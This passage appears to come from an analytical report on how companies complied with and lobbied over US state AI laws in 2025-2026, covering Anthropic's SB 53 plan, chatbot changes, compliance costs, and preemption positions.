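The clearest public acts of compliance came from frontier developers. Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported.

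Changes to chatbots are harder to trace to one state. Character.AI was facing private lawsuits and several state investigations when it removed open-ended chats for minors. Minnesota's nudification ban was at most one reason xAI changed Grok. An eWeek headline credited the ban, but xAI was already under pressure from California and other states over the same kind of images.

A company that changes its product everywhere also hides the effect of any single law. If a chatbot operator gives all its users the reminders that New York requires, an observer in Ohio sees them but can't tell whether the operator was following New York's law or its own policy. When a company withholds a feature in only one state, the change is easier to attribute to that state's law, but someone has to compare the product in different places to notice the difference.

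### What compliance cost

Businesses often called compliance expensive without estimating the cost. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that many state bills would impose costs far beyond the state's borders, require complex administrative work, and burden "even small developers" with no connection to the state.

The firm invests in start-ups, so it benefits if they have fewer rules, but its point about size is partly right. Much of the work costs about the same whether a company is large or small. If an inventory of AI tools, new notices and a system for keeping records cost $100,000 in the first year, that would be 0.08% of revenue for a lender that takes in $120 million and 2% for a start-up with $5 million.

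The argument is weaker against the laws that states passed. The frontier laws and California's rules on automated decisions do not apply to most small companies. The argument applies better to Colorado's law because it has no general exemption for small companies, although it covers only those that do business in the state.

Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce could not cite an official figure for compliance costs in Colorado. A sound estimate would have to leave out work that companies needed to do anyway, such as testing a loan model for unlawful discrimination. It would also depend on how many people ask for a human review, which nobody could observe before the law took effect.

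Outsiders can learn little about the cost of compliance from company accounts. Upstart, for example, called compliance costly, but its income statement has no separate line for it. It spent $80.4 million on general, administrative and other expenses in the second quarter of 2026, and the cost of following state AI laws could be a large or trivial part of that.

### Lobbying

Many companies tried to change the rules while preparing to follow them. Their positions on preemption were more varied than simple support or opposition.

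Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to govern the national AI market and states to police harmful uses within their borders. Under that division, a state could punish a lender for using AI to discriminate but could not tell a developer how to build its models. Eight days after OpenAI published its "reverse federalism" blueprint in June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic also called for independent safety testing of the most powerful models (Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore both accept federal preemption, but Anthropic put more emphasis on what Congress would have to enact first.

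Both companies also lobbied in the states. In *The State AI Law War* (2026), Tokmakov, a California lawyer, drew on Politico's reporting to argue that the two were pushing hard for opposite kinds of state law, and concluded that the patchwork of state laws was permanent. That conclusion goes too far, because a company can support a state law to create a model for Congress, as OpenAI openly proposed to do. A company can also support a state law that requires little change in what it does. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law.

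Business groups representing companies that use AI tools took a more practical approach in Colorado, where they asked the state for more time to comply. This suggests they were not confident that a court or Congress would remove the law before January, since they would otherwise have had little reason to ask. Turning to the state also made sense because Colorado's legislature had already given employers more lasting relief than any federal agency had.

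Companies could not rely on party politics when deciding where to lobby. On health insurers' use of AI, KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance* placed Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and Maryland's Democratic-led government on one side, and President Trump and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, on the other. An insurer that expected Republican states not to regulate its AI could have been wrong about Florida.
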